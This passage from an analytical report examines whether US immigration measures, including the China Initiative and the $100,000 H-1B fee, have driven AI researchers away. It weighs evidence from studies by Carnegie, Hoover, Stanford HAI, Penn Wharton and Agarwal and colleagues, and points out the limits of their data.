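It is hard to say how much of this the Initiative caused. By 2018 the number of junior scientists returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields, so most of the growth came before the investigations. China was also spending heavily on science during this period, and the last two years fell in the pandemic. Unlike the H-1B studies, this study has no comparison group of similar scientists who escaped the pressure, so its data are not enough to separate the Initiative's effect from other changes after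 2018. The count of returnees also includes students who published during an American PhD and then went home as planned. Xie and colleagues say that far fewer scientists returned than stayed.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academics and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. But the respondents were not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Many who think about leaving may also stay, and 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

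Even so, some of the people involved were the kind of researchers the AI debate is about. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a return to China in 2019 and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that spread on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending such scientists home. The article shows how people in China saw the move, but it isn't evidence of Zhu's reasons for returning.

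The US can also lose research even when no scientists leave. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, a study of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, found that scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost access to their federal funding for several years.

### Early evidence on the $100,000 payment

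Within two weeks of the proclamation, economists and industry insiders told Reuters that American companies would move more work to their centres in India (*Trump's H-1B curbs speed US work shift to India*, 2025). Glennon's results make that plausible. But India already had 1,700 such centres, more than half the world's total, so further growth there would not by itself show that the payment caused it.

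The most detailed 2026 estimates are simulations. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) uses lottery registrations from fiscal year 2024, about 60% of which were for workers abroad and so would have been subject to the $100,000 fee. It projects that employers would pay the fee for only 30% to 56% of those workers, which would eliminate between 27% and 42% of all registrations. This need not reduce the number of H-1B workers, because other entrants would fill the freed places as long as entrants still outnumbered places.

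The workers who would drop out do not look much like AI researchers. Only 1% of those subject to the payment had a doctorate, compared with 7.8% of those exempt. The payment would apply to 6.5% of registrations for former students at US universities and 16% of those for Chinese citizens. Together with the weighted lottery, it could raise the share of lottery winners with doctorates from 5.7% to as much as 9.5%. On these numbers, the payment might help a new American-trained PhD join an AI company, but it would hurt a researcher the same company wanted to hire from Paris or Beijing.

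In *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, And Employer Demand* (2026), George Borjas estimated that H-1B workers earn 16% less than comparable Americans, which would give employers a reason to pay a large fee. In his model, a six-figure fee has little or no effect on how many they hire, even if they offshore some of the jobs. This is compatible with Glennon, since one company can move some work abroad while others apply for the visas it gives up. Borjas was an adviser to the White House until early 2026. Critics told Bloomberg Law, in *Research Backing $100,000 H-1B Fee Under Fire Ahead of Hearing* (2026), that errors had distorted his estimate of the wage gap. His revised paper, described in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, puts the gap at 15.5% and keeps the main conclusion.

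Employers seem to have responded to the payment mostly by changing whom they hired within the US. *Trump's Other Tariff*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the payment, cites a court filing showing that employers petitioned for thousands fewer affected workers. It also cites reports that staffing firms for large technology companies turned to recent graduates and other immigrants already in the country, who were exempt. Neither source shows where the workers who missed out went. DHS has since proposed fees that would also apply to recent graduates, so the response to the first payment is a poor guide to how employers would respond to the new fees.

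## Where AI researchers work and where they say they would go

The H-1B studies cover graduates in general, but other research follows people who work on AI. Most Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked in the US in 2019 still do. There has been more change among those who might have moved to the US since then. The US gains far fewer AI researchers from abroad than it did in 2022, and more of China's best now build their careers at home. Many more researchers say in surveys that they are thinking about leaving the US than have left, according to the records.

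### Who stayed in the US

The most direct evidence comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It started from a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. The Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the US and China, had collected the sample for its Global AI Talent Tracker, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Exactly 100 of the authors were of Chinese origin and worked or studied at American institutions in 2019.

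By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were in other countries. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79% and 92%.

Even the low end of that range is not an exodus. In *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, the Georgetown research centre CSET found that 91% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in AI were still in the country five years later. CSET's figures run only to 2018, and the Carnegie group included professors and company researchers as well as students, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a sharp break. The 75% rise in departures of Chinese-origin scientists after the China Initiative began is compatible with this, because departures can rise steeply from a low base while most people stay.

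The ten who went to China are important despite their small number. Five became professors at top universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. American start-ups now build products on them. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are professors at American universities and 41 work for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms.

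Carnegie fixed its group in 2019, so it excludes anyone who arrived later or decided not to come. Many of the 87 have probably had time to get green cards, and the new H-1B rules would not apply to those who did. The follow-up appeared less than three months after the $100,000 payment began. It also leaves out researchers from India, Europe and everywhere else.

### Researchers who never came

Older figures from the same tracker show why new arrivals matter more than departures. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of sampled authors working in the US fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. Over the same period, people of Chinese origin went from 29% of authors to nearly half.

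Departures cannot explain much of that shift. The ten people who went to China were about 2.5% of the 2019 authors working in the US. Unless other nationalities left at a far higher rate, most of the change came from new authors who had trained in China and stayed there. A falling share also does not necessarily mean fewer researchers in the US, since China's numbers could have grown faster.

American policy may still have played a part. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how, from 2018, Chinese students faced long delays in renewing their visas and talk of a complete ban on Chinese students. But Chinese companies and universities were catching up at the same time, so researchers could do frontier work without moving to the United States or working in a second language.

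DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose models unsettled American markets in January 2025. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had some American affiliation, and most of those are now in China.

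The Hoover and Carnegie results look contradictory because the studies sampled different groups. Carnegie started with people who were working in the US and checked who had left. Hoover started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so it was bound to find many who had gone back. Hoover's figures therefore cannot show what share of American-trained researchers return to China.

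Many of the returners had also spent little time in the US. Zegart and Johnston's original study of five DeepSeek papers, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of the authors with US ties had spent just one year in the country. That looks more like an exchange or a visiting post than a career that a visa refusal cut short. In the larger 2026 group, however, most of the 13 people who had spent five or more years in the US had also returned.

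### How many still move to the US

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year.

The chart that accompanies the claim instead shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall by a much larger percentage than arrivals. For example, if 500 people arrived and 264 left in one year, and 250 arrived and 224 left in a later year, arrivals would have halved but net flow would have fallen by 89%.

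The data come from Zeki, a company that has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models, a far broader group than NeurIPS authors. The American net gain of these people peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, and the decimals in the chart are consistent with monthly head counts, so 26.0 would mean about 312 people over a year. The table converts other countries' figures the same way.

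| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Approximate net gain or loss over a year | Per 1,000 already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 220,520 | +312 | +1.4 |
| UK | 34,370 | +62 | +1.8 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −2.7 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | −4.0 |

Britain gained slightly more than the US relative to its size, but its gain of 62 people is small compared with the fall of roughly 3,600 a year in the American figure since 2022. Canada attracted many AI researchers around 2020 but was losing them by 2025, two years after it offered permits to H-1B holders. US restrictions therefore do not appear to be diverting large numbers of AI researchers to either country.

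Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that departures from the US are falling as well as arrivals, which suggests that researchers are moving less rather than leaving in large numbers. It describes India as turning from an exporter of AI talent into a net gainer, although India still lost more talent than it gained in 2025. The Indian trend is nearly the reverse of the American one because the US has long been the main destination for Indian AI talent. Some Indians who would once have moved to the US may now be staying in India.

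The timing also weakens the case against the 2025 restrictions. If the 80% drop in the last year refers to net flow, net flow in 2024 was still about 130, and about two-thirds of the fall from the 2022 peak had already happened. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* dates the start of the decline to late 2022, when large American technology companies were cutting thousands of jobs. Layoffs can reduce migration without any change in visa policy, because companies cutting staff recruit fewer people from abroad and H-1B holders who lose their jobs usually have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. The drop in 2025 fits the start of Trump's second term better, but most of that year had passed before he signed the $100,000 proclamation.

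Some of the 2025 drop may come from delays in the data. Zeki relies on public career records and assumes people are still in their last known country until they update their profiles, which they often do late. A student who arrives to start a doctorate may also be missing from the data until their first paper or model appears. Both delays would hide recent moves more than old ones. Zeki also does not cover China, so its figures cannot show whether the US is losing researchers to its main rival.

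LinkedIn's data cover a broader group, people who list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. They show the US still gaining these workers in 2025, though two charts in Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) give different rates, 1.22 and 0.92 per 10,000 LinkedIn members. Canada's rates in the two charts, 1.23 and 0.07, are too far apart to rely on.

### What people say they would do

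In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers in the US, and about 75% said they were considering leaving, according to *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI. *Nature* polled its own readers, so angry or worried people had more reason to answer, and there is no meaningful response rate. The respondents came from all of science, and their complaint was about the research environment under Trump. The poll also took place six months before the $100,000 payment, so it doesn't measure the reaction to that policy.

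Recorded moves are far rarer than survey answers suggest. Of the 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Carnegie followed, 13 left in six years, while 61% of the Chinese-origin academics who answered Xie and colleagues' survey had thought about leaving. These are different groups, so the two figures don't show what share of those who consider leaving actually go. Moving can mean giving up a laboratory, a salary and a partner's job, so surveys like these are better evidence of discontent than of future migration.

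*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 610 past participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. The survey asked where they had applied to university, where they were accepted and where they would have gone if they could have studied anywhere. The respondents equal about 11% of the 5,666 people who took part between 2009 and 2018, though some respondents had competed before 2009. The survey was sent through national representatives, some of whom never passed it on, so it has no true response rate.

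Among participants from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study in the US, but only 25% did. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from participants' university offers that if the US closed its borders, the share of this group studying in their home country would rise from 51% to 71%. This is because most of those who went to the US had no offer from a third country.

People the US turns away will not necessarily move to a rival country. In the short run, most of these students would have stayed at home, though for Chinese students home is itself the rival country. If a restriction lasted, later applicants could apply to Britain or Canada as well, so the share going to rival countries would probably grow.

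### What a researcher loses by going elsewhere

Agarwal and colleagues also studied the careers of about 2,200 people who won olympiad medals between 1981 and 2000. They compared the mathematical publications of medallists who had moved abroad with those of medallists who had stayed, weighting each publication by its citations. They controlled for olympiad score, country and year, so they were comparing people who had shown similar ability as teenagers.

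Their estimates imply that medallists who moved to the US produced about 5.2 times as much as those who stayed at home, compared with 2.8 times for those who moved to Britain and 3.2 times for those who moved to other countries. A medallist who went to Britain instead of the US would therefore produce a little over half as much, and one who stayed at home about a fifth.

In the paper's detailed results, migrants to the US produced between 1.6 and 1.9 times as much as migrants to other countries, measured by publications. The abstract puts the American advantage higher, describing migrants to the US as "up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries". But the sixfold figure compares migrants to the US with people who stayed at home, and it refers to invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. O'Brien's point that the US would lose more than a rival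 gained still holds, but the difference is much smaller than sixfold.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. American universities may pick the most driven medallists, who might have done well anywhere, and olympiad scores don't measure drive. The researchers could not trace 45% of the medallists and counted them all as having stayed at home. If many of them had left mathematics, counting them this way would lower the average for stayers and exaggerate the benefit of moving, though it should affect the comparison between destinations less. The British estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.7 times the output of those who stayed, which includes the American figure.

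The gap could also shrink if enough people went elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that migrants do well in the US partly because so many other talented migrants are there. A researcher who moved to Toronto alone would not get that benefit, but a rival country that attracted a large group at once might offer some of it.

### Visas against other reasons

Money mattered more than immigration policy to the young mathematicians. When Agarwal and colleagues asked why they had not applied to American universities, 57% of those from developing countries and 37% of those from rich ones called tuition or living costs a very important reason. About 11% to 15% said the same of the immigration climate. In a hypothetical choice between a funded place and an unfunded one at a higher-ranked university, 54% chose the funded place.

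The survey respondents were choosing a first degree and needed only a student visa. An AI researcher with a new doctorate faces the H-1B lottery and a long wait for a green card, and probably worries less about tuition. The survey also predates the measures of 2025 and 2026. If the proposed fees for Optional Practical Training took effect and universities passed them on to students, immigration policy would raise the cost of studying in the US, and the survey's distinction between cost and immigration policy would no longer hold.

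Established researchers have strong professional reasons to choose the US or China. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the US in 2025, 30 from China, and one each from Britain and Canada, though the British count may understate what Google DeepMind does in London. The US also has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, and Sheehan and Zhuang note its large advantage over China in advanced chips. Someone who wants to train the largest models therefore has few countries to choose from, even if others offer easy visas. Many of Carnegie's 87 have moved from universities into companies, which is consistent with this, since companies can usually offer more computing power and higher pay.

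Britain and Canada can make visas easy to get much faster than they can build an AI industry comparable to America's. Their programmes are therefore most likely to attract researchers who already have a good offer there or who need less computing power. China has both a comparable industry and many researchers who need no visa, so its growing share of AI authors owes more to the jobs it can offer its own graduates than to any programme for foreigners.

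Visas still matter, because a researcher who prefers the US for its colleagues and computers needs permission to work there. People can tolerate delays and uncertainty for a good job, which may be why so many stayed after 2018. But someone who loses the lottery three times may leave despite having a good job and every other reason to stay.
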